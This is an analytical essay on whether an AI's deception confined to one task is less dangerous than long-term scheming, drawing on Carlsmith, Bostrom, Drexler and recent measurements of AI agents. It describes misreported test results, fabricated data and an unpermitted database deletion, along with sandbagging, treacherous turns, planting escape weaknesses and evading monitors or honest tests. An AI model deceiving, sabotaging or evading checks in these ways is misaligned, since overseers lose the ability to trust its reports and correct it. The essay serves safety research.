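# Is AI deception confined to a single task less dangerous than long-term strategic deception?

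## What separates deception within one episode from long-term deception

AI deception is behaviour by an AI system that systematically causes people to hold false beliefs because those beliefs serve the system's objective. AI safety researchers classify it by how far into the future that objective extends. A system may mislead people only to do well on its current task, or as part of a plan that spans many tasks and could, in the worst case, end with people losing control of AI altogether. Many researchers regard deception within a single task as the milder problem. Others think this view rests on assumptions that become less reliable as AI systems grow more capable and take on longer tasks.

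### Deception, scores and episodes

The definition of deception deliberately leaves out consciousness. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count an AI system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The system need not literally have the goal of producing those beliefs, as long as the falsehoods serve an outcome that its training or function promotes. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), uses a similar test but also requires the person to act on the false belief in a way that benefits the system. Words such as "want" and "goal", which are common in this literature, are therefore shorthand for whatever a system's behaviour reliably steers toward.

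The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a clear example of deception. CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, promised England its support in the North Sea, then urged Germany to move there because England was expecting that support. Mistakes do not count as deception, but with software agents the two can be very hard to tell apart. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from AI agents that edit files and run commands for software developers, and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support. In one case, an agent assured a developer that its repair guaranteed the existence of certain database tables, but the repair code discarded every database command because each block of commands began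 with a comment. The record doesn't show whether the false assurance served an objective or the agent misjudged its own work, so Yang and colleagues call such claims "unfaithful" rather than deceptive. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, reduce this ambiguity by giving the agent the facts. If a tool reports that a file does not exist and the agent then announces a successful download, ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

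In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a grader (a person, another model or an automatic check) gives the attempt a score, also called a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode is one bounded run of the system, such as a conversation, a coding task or a game of chess, over which the grader scores its performance. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode more tightly as the set of actions that share a reward. By this definition, if a model writes a program and then earns a separate score for reviewing it, one transcript contains two episodes. If several transcripts feed into one score, they make up a single episode. Carlsmith points out that the unit developers call an episode may differ from the stretch of time that training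 actually pressures a model to care about. An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances of a popular model run at once, each normally handling one episode.

Episode-bounded deception serves only an objective within the current episode, while strategic deception serves an objective beyond it, such as gaining power later. The distinction depends on when the episode ends, not on a fixed number of days. If a developer scores an agent once on a six-month project, a lie in January that helps it in May is still episode-bounded.

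### One report, two objectives

Suppose a company asks a coding assistant to write a login system and run forty tests on it. Thirty-nine pass, and one fails because the system still accepts expired credentials. The assistant reports that all tests pass and the code is ready to ship.

In one version of the story, the assistant has tried to fix the fault and failed. The grader will read only the final message, and a message that reports no problems earns a better rating than an honest one. This is score-seeking, which means trying to get a high score from whatever is grading the current actions, regardless of instructions or side effects. The assistant has no use for the fault, and working code would have suited it just as well. In the other version, the assistant could easily have fixed the fault but leaves it in place because other instances of the same model will be working inside the company's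 systems some months from now, and a login that accepts old credentials will give them an unmonitored way in.

The code, the fault and the sentence in the report are identical, so somebody who examines only those cannot tell the two assistants apart. This is a general problem in machine learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

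A change of circumstances affects the two assistants differently. If they learn that the grader will rerun every test, the score-seeking assistant does best by fixing the fault or admitting it. The scheming assistant may fix this fault and hide another that no test covers, or accept a bad score to keep its way in. If they learn instead that the company will delete the code tonight, the scheming assistant no longer has a reason to leave the fault alone, but the score-seeking assistant still has the same reason to lie about it. Carlsmith makes the same contrast between software written to impress a naive, non-technical supervisor as much as possible, bugs and all, and software written to embezzle money without the supervisor noticing. A weak supervisor can miss the problems in both, but the embezzling software does its damage by design, while the bugs in the other program fall wherever the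 supervisor happens not to look.

Current systems often behave like the score-seeking assistant. Xu and colleagues wrote 1,532 tasks in paired versions with the same facts, one neutral and one that added a reason to deceive: a threat, a prize, a gap in the checking or a clash between two demands. On the coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Sol deceived in 1.6% of neutral runs and 31.7% of the altered ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 20.37% to 64.35%. Another AI model labelled the runs and agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of 100. The added reasons all lay inside the task, so the increase is what one would expect from episode-bounded deception. It doesn't prove that the deception was episode-bounded, because an AI that needed good scores now for some later plan would respond to the same threats and prizes.

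### Reward-on-the-episode seekers and schemers

Carlsmith's terms for this difference have become standard. He starts with training-gaming, in which an AI understands its training process and aims to score well on it. He compares such an AI to an engineer who works to get good performance reviews rather than to make good widgets. Some engineers like this simply value a good review, while others want the raise that follows and, eventually, a nicer house.

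A reward-on-the-episode seeker is an AI that values a high score on the current episode for its own sake. A schemer is an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith lists three requirements for scheming: the AI must understand its situation, care about consequences after the episode ends, and conclude that scoring well now is a good route to power. An AI that wants to maximise its reward over all time, and plays along in training to gain the power to do so, also counts as a schemer on his definition, because the classification depends on how far ahead the AI's goal extends rather than on what the goal is.

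Both kinds of AI will misrepresent themselves when honesty would reduce their reward. Carlsmith still considers schemers more frightening, mainly because they try harder to stay hidden and have a motive for what he calls early undermining, in which an AI that cannot yet take power sabotages human oversight so that it can benefit later. The login fault in the scheming assistant's code is a small example of this.

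### The treacherous turn

The classic account of where long-term deception might lead comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), excerpted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his scenario, driverless vehicles crash less often over decades as engineers make them smarter, and people reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a much more general system and tests it in a sealed environment, where it becomes more cooperative as its intelligence rises. Because all the evidence suggests the system is safe, the group releases it. Once the system is strong enough, it stops cooperating without warning and starts to reshape the world to suit its own values. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

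In the version that matters most here, the AI behaved well while it was weak as a tactic, because people would have shut down or altered it otherwise. This tactic makes sense only if the AI's objective extends beyond the episode, as shown by a toy example that Carlsmith borrows from the AI researcher Evan Hubinger and his co-authors. Trainers want a robot to go to place A, but the robot wants to go to place B. It will make five runs, and the trainers can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, the trainers alter it so that it goes to A on the remaining four. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. A robot that cares about the total over all five runs therefore does best to pretend. A robot that cares only about reaching B on the present run goes there immediately and reveals its goal. A robot that wants only the present run's reward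 goes to A whenever that earns the reward, and it has no other destination to wait for.

Bostrom's variations on the treacherous turn show which parts of the story are essential. The AI need not survive. It might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the wreck put more trust in its successor, which they will give similar goals. In this case only the objective has to last. In another variation, the AI doesn't pretend at first. It aims to make its sponsor happy, and for years it sincerely gives helpful answers and earns money, until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Carlsmith points out that Bostrom's original definition covers this case, although many people now use the term only for planned betrayal. An AI whose objective is confined to one episode has no motive of its own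 for that kind of planned betrayal. It could still suddenly discover a more effective and much more harmful way to achieve its objective, provided that the method fits inside the episode.

### Four meanings of "less dangerous"

Deception within one episode doesn't always do less harm per act than long-term deception, though that may be what people mean when they call it less dangerous. In the login example, the same fault ships in both versions, so a stranger with old credentials can log in either way. A false test report on hospital dosing software could kill someone, while a planted weakness harms no one if it is never used.

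"Less dangerous" may mean a smaller chance of human disempowerment, in which people permanently lose the ability to control AI systems or direct their own future. How far ahead an AI's objective extends matters most directly for this risk, since taking power from people would probably require long preparation.

Or they may mean that the deception is easier to detect. But detection reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Alex Mallen considers fitness-seekers, a family of AIs that includes score-seekers and whose motives centre on doing well in training and evaluation. He expects developers to notice such AIs' misbehaviour at first, but thinks it may never look damning enough to make developers much more careful.

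A fourth meaning is total expected harm, which depends on how often each kind of deception happens and how bad it is. With invented figures, for example, ten thousand false reports that cost $1,000 each do $10 million of damage. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a hidden weakness leads to a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $1 million, so on those numbers the false reports are worse. If the possible loss were $100 billion, the expected cost would be $100 million, ten times the damage from the false reports. The real frequencies and harms are mostly unknown, though Yang and colleagues give some idea of the harm in everyday cases. When developers challenged an unfaithful claim, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 further messages from them and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time from the agent.

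The answer can depend on what "dangerous" means, and in Mallen's view it does. He thinks fitness-seekers are notably safer than schemers and easier to defend against, but also more likely to arise. He also thinks they risk some of the same catastrophes and would pose an enormous risk once their abilities far exceeded those of people.

### The claims in dispute

Three claims support the view that deception confined to one episode is less dangerous. The first is that it is inconsistent across episodes. Each instance pursues its own score, so instances share no goal, and Mallen expects that a reward-seeking instance would readily inform on another for a reward. For example, if a fresh copy of the score-seeking assistant is rewarded for finding faults in last week's login code, it should report the fault. The second is that such deception is easier to catch, because an AI that cares only about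 the current episode has to take what it wants now and has little reason to mind if somebody finds out next month. The third is that it cannot build toward a treacherous turn, for the reason the robot example illustrates. All three claims depend on the AI's objective not extending beyond the episode.

Critics have two main replies, and neither depends on the AI having a long-term plan. A single output can do irreversible harm, whatever the motive behind it. Xu and colleagues mention a user of the AI coding platform Replit who reported that its agent had fabricated data and test results to hide failures and had deleted a live production database without permission. The deletion was not itself a lie, but false reports like these keep people from learning about a problem while there may still be time to fix it.

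The other reply concerns approval-driven deception, in which an AI misleads the person or model judging its output to get a better judgement. The same pressure that leads a clumsy system to write "all tests pass" could lead a more capable one to fake a convincing test log as well. If so, today's score-seekers are easy to catch because their skill is limited, and that may not last. Even now, catching deception can require checking more than the AI's report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The reports gave no reliable sign of what the agents had skipped, so the researchers had to compare them with the files each agent had opened.

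## Drexler's argument from bounded services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gave an early and detailed account of how very capable AI could have objectives that end with its tasks. It responded to the picture in Bostrom's book of a single general-purpose agent that improves itself and pursues its goals indefinitely.

### Services in place of an agent

Drexler calls his alternative comprehensive AI services. A service delivers a particular result on request, such as a translation, a proof or a spacecraft design. The collection becomes general because one of the services develops new services. If a hospital needs a tool that nobody has built, development systems ask the staff what they want, propose designs, then build and test a product. The finished product does its job and has no part in redesigning itself.

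Drexler's favourite example is translation. To translate well, a system may need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, and it might eventually outdo any human translator, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. How much a system knows is separate from how far into the future its objective extends, and he thinks many fears about superintelligence confuse the two.

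### Why a bounded task gives no reason to plan ahead

Bostrom had argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate ones: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. This tendency, called instrumental convergence, explains why an agent might attempt a treacherous turn. Drexler points out that the argument applies only to agents whose final goals concern the future. He also draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, a superintelligent system can have a goal that is complete once it has translated a sentence, and any effort it spent on securing its own survival would be wasted.

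A narrow goal isn't enough by itself. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky observed around 1990 that an agent trying to play the best possible chess could have a use for every resource within reach, which it would convert into chess-playing machinery. So the objective must also limit time and penalize resource use and side effects. Drexler thinks practical services meet these conditions more or less naturally, because customers want results soon and at a reasonable cost. This is plausible for computing time but less so for side effects, which count against a system only if somebody measures them. The grader in the login example, for instance, doesn't penalize a security fault that it doesn't detect.

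He also argues from efficiency. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record, because designing hard for one purpose removes whatever doesn't serve it. Developers who select AI components for speed and economy should likewise end up removing irrelevant planning, and such components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". Long-running deception takes extra work, because the system must model its overseers, keep track of what it is hiding and judge when to act. But the extra work might be very small. Leaving the expired-credentials fault in place takes less work than repairing it, so selection for efficiency would not obviously penalise the scheming assistant.

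One part of Drexler's 2019 account has held up poorly. He expected an efficient translation system to have no ability to plan a vehicle's path. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), reviewing the report in *Book Review*, wrote similarly that nobody could ask a service that ran presidential campaigns to design a rocket, any more than they could ask Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. But large language models translate, write code and answer medical questions with a single set of learned parameters. By 2023 Drexler had accepted that one general technology could supply many distinct services, but argued that general ability makes it easier to fit a system to a narrow role. That may be so, but the limit then comes from the role people give the model, and the model may be able to do a great deal outside it.

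### Whether the services could conspire

People who worry about superintelligence have long considered oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An obvious precaution is to put the same question to several oracles and have them criticise each other's answers. The standard objection is that they would all tell the same lie. In his reply, Drexler treats the oracles as actors that may have reasons to deceive, and no longer assumes that they are harmless.

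Suppose a city asks one AI system to design a dam and ten others to look for faults in the design. If any one critic can expose a dangerous flaw, a lie about the dam works only if all ten keep quiet. Each critic sees the design once and has no memory of previous cases, so it can't reward another system for past silence or punish one that reported a flaw. It also doesn't see most of what the others do. If the critics have different training, different information and opposing objectives, none can be confident that the rest share its goals. Collusion is easier when the actors are few and similar, when the scheme can tolerate a few defectors, when the same actors meet repeatedly and watch each other's choices, and when they all know these conditions hold.

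Developers also have ordinary reasons to prefer the safer arrangement. Competing proposals improve the answer, critics reject bad proposals, and a fixed system without memory can handle many separate problems. In the hardest case Drexler considers, superintelligent systems deduce that others like themselves exist and coordinate without communicating. He answers that such systems would also deduce the existence of judges and competitors unlike themselves, and would see that a joint lie was risky. All of this is reasoning about incentives, and he offers no experiment in which systems had the chance to collude and failed to do so.

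### From services to deception

Put together, these passages support an argument about deception that Drexler himself doesn't lay out in one place:

1. A service's objective ends with its task, so it has no stake in later tasks.
2. Services have different tasks, and some do well by exposing the mistakes of others, so they have no shared agenda.
3. Services differ in training, information and role, so a falsehood that gets past one may be exposed by another.
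4. A service that deceives therefore has no long-term project for the deception to serve, and no allies to continue one.

Drexler states the point about bounded objectives explicitly and argues at length for varied systems that check one another. His claim about shared agendas is weaker than the one in the list. He argues that a group of rational agents need not behave like a single agent, since there is no standard way to add up their preferences and they may well compete. His readers strengthen this to the claim that such groups do not behave like a single agent, and they add the conclusion about deception and the comparison with strategic deception. Drexler's purpose was to show that people could have very powerful AI without building agents with open-ended goals.

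The most doubtful step in Drexler's argument is the inference from a bounded task to a bounded objective. A company can give the scheming login assistant a fully bounded task, with a deadline and a budget, but the assistant's goals for what happens months later come from its training, and the task does not reveal them. Drexler expects such goals to be absent mainly because of the efficiency argument, which is weak when hiding a goal takes almost no resources.

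He also argues that reward in reinforcement learning is a signal that adjusts a system, and that the trained system need not seek it. If he is right, nobody should assume that a system trained on rewards seeks reward on the episode, or that it cares only about its task.

### Misleading the customer

Even if every step of the argument holds, a service may still have reason to mislead the person it serves. Drexler discusses this in connection with advice. Suppose training scores an adviser on the result its client eventually gets. Let p be the probability that the client follows the advice, V the value of the result if they do, and W the value if they carry on as before. The adviser's expected score is pV + (1 − p)W. The adviser can raise this score by giving better advice, which raises V, or, whenever V is greater than W, by giving more persuasive advice, which raises p.

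For example, plan A would earn the client $10 million, but the client is only 50% likely to accept it if the adviser describes its risks honestly. Plan B would earn $8 million, and the client is 90% likely to accept it. If doing nothing earns nothing, A has an expected value of $5 million and B of $7.2 million, so an honest adviser with this objective recommends B, the worse plan. A dishonest adviser could hide A's risks, and if that raised the chance of acceptance to 90%, A's expected value would rise to $9 million.

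Drexler proposes scoring the adviser only on V, the value of the result if the client follows the advice. Plan A then beats plan B by 10 to 8, and the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating, because the probability of acceptance no longer affects the score. This works well when someone can work out V, but often nobody can, or not until years later. In the meantime, the easiest thing to collect is the client's opinion of the answer, and a service trained on those opinions is scored on how appealing its answers are.

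Drexler expects competition to push in this direction. He writes that if developers' success depends on demand for their systems' output, the most appealing advice will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. He mentions the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training objectives included making conversations as long as possible, and expects a great deal of AI to please the people it harms. A service can do all this without having long-term goals.

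Alexander's review extends the problem beyond advice. Drawing on worries he credits to Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, Alexander suggests that AI services will be better at meeting objective criteria than at doing what people vaguely want. For example, a service can maximise a website's clicks much more easily than it can give visitors real value. He says that Drexler doesn't specifically discuss this, although Drexler's remarks on appealing but harmful advice come close. The risk of deception therefore varies with the kind of work. When a customer can check the result, say by rerunning forty tests, a service gains little from a false report. When the customer wants something hard to measure, such as a fair summary of a medical controversy, the service is optimising a measurable substitute, and creating a false impression may be the easiest way to score well on it.

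Drexler's partial answer is to train models to predict human approval from the enormous written record of people's opinions about what other people do, including law, fiction, history and news. Such a model should capture what people care about much better than a customer's rating does, and it could flag objectionable plans. But it judges a plan only as described, so if it were falsely told that all forty tests pass, it would presumably approve. Catching the lie requires a critic that can run the tests itself, so the protection comes from independent checking rather than from the service's lack of long-term goals.

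### When every service is a copy

Relying on a single model weakens independent checking. Drexler describes diversity among AI systems as essential to such checking, and he lists similarity between actors among the conditions that make collusion easier. He foresaw developers running one architecture an indefinite number of times, but assumed they would train it on varied data and deploy it in varied configurations. If a company uses one model as programmer, tester and security reviewer and changes only the instructions, all three roles share the same training.

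How much this matters depends on what the model is like. If it is a score-seeker, then, as Mallen expects, a tester rewarded for finding faults should still report the programmer's. But the two are likely to share blind spots. If the programmer overlooked expired credentials because nothing in its training drew attention to them, the tester may overlook them too, without any collusion.

If the model is a schemer, its copies probably share the same long-term goal. The tester would then have a reason to let the fault through, and it would not need a message from the programmer, because it could work out the plan by considering what it would have done itself. Drexler's reply to the hardest case fails here because it relied on the systems deducing that others unlike themselves existed, and this company has none. Copying therefore weakens his argument most in the case where the checks matter most.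 Experiments are needed to find out whether instances cooperate in this way.

By 2023, Drexler argued that developers could make copies of one model differ through further training, reinforcement learning and different instructions, and could choose whether the copies communicated or shared lasting memory. Further training on a different objective might well produce a useful critic. Instructions alone seem a weaker safeguard, because they change the model's task without changing any goals it acquired in earlier training.

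### Concessions and later changes

Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He thought people would probably build general-purpose agents unless somebody actively prevented it, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build. He also took seriously the possibility that combinations of services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, since evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler creatures. In one of his examples, a system with full access to the internet is trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall and then crash a power grid to make it fall. He worried about deliberate misuse too. He hoped that capable services would arrive before dangerous agents and help people to contain them.

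Alexander doubted that developers would stop at services, though he reached no firm conclusion. He wondered whether agents might be easier to train, for example by letting AIs learn in simulated worlds much as evolution shaped humans. He also wondered whether advanced thinking can be separated from agency, since a thinker has to decide what to read or whom to ask next. An AI that acts on its plans also seemed to him more effective than one that only hands them to a human, so he expected pressure to build agents. Drexler agrees that people will hand over control where speed is decisive, as in missile guidance or financial trading. But he argues that strategy usually leaves time for deliberation, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can offer its users excellent options instead.

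Language models made Drexler more worried about agents. In 2023 he said he had meant the services model to add to existing concerns about agents, and that dangerous superintelligent ones could emerge fairly easily, perhaps unavoidably. A model with no goals of its own might still play an AI bent on conquest if someone prompted it to.

A later synthesis of his articles, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, puts more weight on institutions. Its approach is modelled on how people organise large projects such as a flight to the Moon. Several AI systems draw up competing plans, and others criticise them. People choose among the plans with AI advice. Specialised systems then carry out the pieces within fixed budgets and authority, and monitors report problems so that people can revise the plan. The project may last for years, but no single system is in charge of all of it. Trust rests on the arrangement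 as a whole, which should keep working when some of its parts are unreliable.

This version assumes less about each component. A planner that misleads people to win approval, or even one with a hidden agenda, should face rivals, critics and human decision-makers. The argument still depends on critics different enough from the planner to notice what it missed or concealed, and on people getting accurate information before they choose. In a footnote, *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists deceptive alignment, in which an AI appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, among the real risks, and classes it as a problem of engineering and governance. Drexler's later case for safety thus rests on both giving systems bounded tasks and containing any system that has hidden long-term goals.

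## Why Carlsmith thinks short-sighted deceivers are easier to handle

Drexler hoped that developers could avoid building systems with troublesome goals. Carlsmith supposes that training has already produced an AI with goals its developers didn't intend, and asks which kind would be less dangerous. He compares schemers with reward-on-the-episode seekers (reward-seekers, for short) and finds schemers scarier for three reasons, each with conditions: reward-seekers are easier to expose, their goals don't extend beyond the episode, and they have less reason to hide their abilities or sabotage oversight.

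### The danger he has in mind

Carlsmith has in mind AIs with roughly human abilities, or at least not vastly greater ones. He worries most about a takeover, in which AIs try to disempower humanity or to benefit from others doing so. He grants that people could lose control without any single AI aiming at it, and that an AI might escape onto the internet merely to have more freedom, but these possibilities worry him less.

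Carlsmith focuses on this level of ability because he expects a stage, perhaps a very short one, when AIs cannot yet take over but could do a great deal of safety research that might help people deal with stronger systems later. An AI doesn't need perfect goals to do this work, as long as it refrains from harmful power-seeking in the situations it actually meets, which developers partly control. A reward-seeker would seize the process that sets its reward if it could, so developers shouldn't give it the opportunity. Even a schemer can do useful work as long as it cannot escape.

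Carlsmith is comparing how easily a supervisor with limited resources could control each kind of AI and put it to work. Someone who worries mainly about everyday false reports, or about systems far more capable than any person, could accept his reasoning and still rank the two kinds differently.

### Honest tests

Carlsmith takes his first point from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Developers can expose a reward-seeker by putting it in an episode where it knows bad behaviour earns a high reward. They might give the AI control over the whole system that scores it and see whether it awards itself full marks, or give it credible evidence that a dishonest answer will score best. In the login example, they could offer the assistant top marks for listing every fault it has knowingly misreported. If it wants only a high score now, it should confess, even if the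 developers will retrain it tomorrow.

Unlike this honest test, a trap tries to trick the AI into revealing itself, for example with a fake chance to escape, and a capable AI might recognise the fake. In an extreme case that Carlsmith credits to Christiano, an AI could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number that people seem very far from being able to factor. No tester could build a trap containing those factors. An honest test avoids this problem because the tester really will give the AI the reward on offer.

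Schemers are harder to test this way because the tester doesn't know what to offer. Carlsmith suggests giving the AI a secure computing cluster to use as it likes, but this is worth little to an AI that wants something it cannot create on a computer. A schemer might also gain more by waiting. If revealing itself would end its chance of a takeover, it should accept only when the offer is worth more to it than a successful takeover multiplied by the chance of success if it stays hidden. For example, if the cluster is worth 1 and a takeover 1,000, a 1% chance of success makes waiting worth 10, so the schemer keeps quiet. If better security cuts that chance to 0.05%, waiting is worth 0.5 and the schemer should take the offer. These numbers are invented, and a real tester would not know the true values. A reward-seeker doesn't weigh the offer against a later takeover, because nothing after the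 episode matters to it.

Carlsmith says that once a test has identified a reward-seeker, developers can predict which incentives it will respond to and use it on work they can check. He thinks it may even be worth learning to create reward-seekers deliberately, perhaps by making the reward process conspicuous during training, if this would make developers more confident that they had not created a schemer.

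Some short-sighted AIs might be even easier to expose. Carlsmith imagines a research assistant that has learned to follow its curiosity during the episode, even when this means being harmful or dishonest. It would do this at the first opportunity, without developers having to offer it anything, even if it knew that it would get a bad score and that training would then change its successors' goals. An assistant that wanted to satisfy its curiosity over all time might hide that curiosity to avoid the change.

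Carlsmith also warns developers to be careful about how they respond when an honest test reveals misbehavior. Suppose a test shows that a model will rewrite its own score, and developers train it to stop. The model may instead learn to rewrite its score only when it thinks nobody will find out, and the test may then no longer reveal the behavior.

### Ambitions that end with the episode

Carlsmith's second point is about how far ahead the AI plans. Suppose no AI will be able to take over, or seize control of the reward process, for at least six months. A reward-seeker whose episode lasts an hour has no incentive to help prepare. It would have an incentive to report evidence that other AIs were planning a takeover if doing so could raise its score. A schemer, by contrast, has reason to help from the start and to keep quiet about what it knows.

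A short time limit also tends to make goals more modest. An AI that wants to make between three and five paperclips before 5 pm today can achieve almost everything it wants without doing anything drastic, whereas one that wants as many paperclips as possible across all time and space can always use more resources. But Carlsmith notes that an AI that wants only to solve a maths problem correctly might still grab huge amounts of computing power to keep checking its answer. He finds the contrast more reassuring when the AI is not arbitrarily powerful, which fits his focus on roughly human-level systems.

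Short-sighted deceivers become harder to handle as episodes get longer. If developers train an agent on year-long projects, a takeover six months away falls inside the episode, and the agent may have reason to prepare for it. This is a realistic possibility, since developers are likely to want agents that can handle long projects. An AI's interest in its reward may also outlast the episode. It might care that nobody ever edits the number recorded as its reward, which would give it a reason to hold on to power indefinitely. Carlsmith doesn't count such an AI as a true reward-on-the-episode seeker, but he advises developers to be careful about changing past rewards, since this could teach a model to protect them.

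A time limit also doesn't prevent an AI from pretending to be harmless until the limit arrives. If people would shut it down or alter it partway through an episode, it has a reason to hide its goals until the end. Over a few minutes, this might mean one false answer. But if the login assistant had a three-month contract and a single score at the end, it might have to mislead every weekly inspection. Carlsmith accepts that over long episodes this can closely resemble scheming.

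### Holding back and early undermining

The third difference concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse at a task than one could. Carlsmith is most interested in tasks that people can check but cannot do themselves, such as finding a proof that mathematicians could verify or a security flaw that engineers would recognise once shown it. Developers can train a model toward a right answer they already know, but if they don't know it and the model never tries an approach that works, they have no success to reward. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model deliberately avoids such approaches.

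In Carlsmith's example, developers want to know whether somebody could hack a particular computer, so they ask an AI to make a blue banana appear on its screen. They can see whether it worked, and they give full marks if it did. A reward-seeker therefore has every reason to try, while a schemer may prefer to fail so that the developers go on believing the computer is secure. If AIs don't deliberately underperform on tasks like this, Carlsmith thinks, people can use their abilities to improve security, understand how models work and make them safe.

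He adds the condition that the episode must contain only the checkable task. Suppose that the hacking test and a larger project share one score, and that developers will take away the AI's network access if it hacks too well. A reward-seeker might then fail the test to protect its score on the project.

In early undermining, an AI does more than withhold its help. It might plant weaknesses in an AI company's code that it could later use to escape, produce safety research designed to fail when that would help a takeover, or manipulate public debate to make it harder for people to coordinate.

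Carlsmith compares software that impresses a naive supervisor with software that embezzles money, mainly to explain what could go wrong with safety research. A reward-seeker would produce research that looks as good as possible to its evaluators. A schemer might produce research that also looks good but contains the mistakes most useful for a takeover. Evaluators might miss the problems in both. But if they found a better way to check research, the reward-seeker would have to improve its work to keep its score, while the schemer could look for mistakes that the new check doesn't cover.

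How much this helps depends on how much of the research people can check. Carlsmith thinks a good deal of it might consist of fairly straightforward experiments with checkable results. Alex Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, is less hopeful because he considers safety research and strategy hard to check. He expects AIs that care about evaluation to do good work only where somebody might verify it.

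Carlsmith is also unsure how much schemers would sabotage. An AI that deliberately fails a checkable task loses reward, and it will probably lose some by sabotaging other tasks too. If people caught it, they could study how its scheming arose and use the case to warn others. A schemer might therefore wait until it was extremely confident of getting away with something, and developers' traps could make that confidence hard to reach. A schemer this cautious would do much the same work as a reward-seeker while people remained in control, so the third difference would mostly disappear. It would still conceal its goals on an honest test and act if a real opportunity came.

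Real systems may also have mixed motives, valuing reward partly for its own sake and partly as a route to power. Carlsmith would ask whether such an AI would fake its way through an honest test or support a takeover long after the episode, and whether it would sandbag or undermine oversight. The stronger its scheming motive, the more likely it is to do these things, but he doesn't think a trace of scheming should settle how people classify it.

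### Mallen's list of safer properties

Mallen makes a similar argument about fitness-seekers, a broader category than Carlsmith's reward-seekers. Some want a high score on the episode, some want training to reinforce each individual action, and others want developers to deploy them. He thinks most are safer than schemers because they lack ambition, are selfish and are easy to notice.

Many short-sighted deceivers are easy to satisfy because they lack ambition, a point Carlsmith doesn't emphasise. A developer loses almost nothing by giving an AI a high score. Mallen suggests that developers could credibly promise such an AI most of what it wants for as long as it appears to cooperate. It would then have less to gain by subverting them, and it might put more effort into being useful and less into gaming the score. He calls the idea speculative and warns that it could make the AI less useful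 or strengthen any more ambitious goals it has. An AI that is easy to satisfy is also easier for others to bribe.

A selfish, reward-seeking copy of a model would inform on another copy. This makes untrusted monitoring, in which one copy of a model monitors another, more practical. Mallen doesn't expect the method to come close to eliminating the risk. For example, if an attack would look harmless even on careful inspection, the monitor may expect a better score for letting it through.

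A fitness-seeker that can't wait may try something brazen when it is about to fail its task, which is one reason Mallen expects people to notice. Developers who saw this would have good evidence that something was wrong with the AI's motives, but they wouldn't necessarily know what, because a schemer might fake the same behaviour.

Mallen's main exception is an AI he calls a deployment influence-seeker, which wants its current patterns of thought to keep directing work after release. It might hide its own misbehaviour, and that of other instances, to keep developers from withdrawing or retraining the model. It would also be relatively hard to satisfy if it wanted to do the most important work. Mallen places it closest to schemers, though he still considers it fairly selfish and doubts that its goal is ambitious enough for it to want to disempower all of humanity.

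The agreement between Mallen and Carlsmith is only modest evidence that they are right, because both work out how an AI would behave if it had a particular goal, and Mallen builds on earlier work in the same tradition. But Mallen has more examples of misbehaviour by real systems, such as models that write code to fit the known test cases instead of solving the problem.

### Whether honest tests would work

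An honest test can expose a reward-seeker only if the AI believes the offer and counts what it is offered as reward. Carlsmith mentions that both conditions can be hard to meet, though he raises the second only in a footnote.

Developers who also use traps may have trouble getting an AI to believe them, because an AI that has seen many fake opportunities has reason to doubt a real one. Mallen proposes that developers always tell the truth about rewards, at least in a designated part of the AI's instructions. He suspects that AIs that learn continually from their work would eventually discover any lies there.

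Some current models already treat such offers with suspicion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of models whose instructions mentioned what a grader preferred. One model decided that the stated preference was a trap and followed the wishes of OpenAI's leadership instead. Another chose the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. The second example is a particular problem for honest tests, since it shows that a model can turn down the reward on offer because it is seeking reward. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

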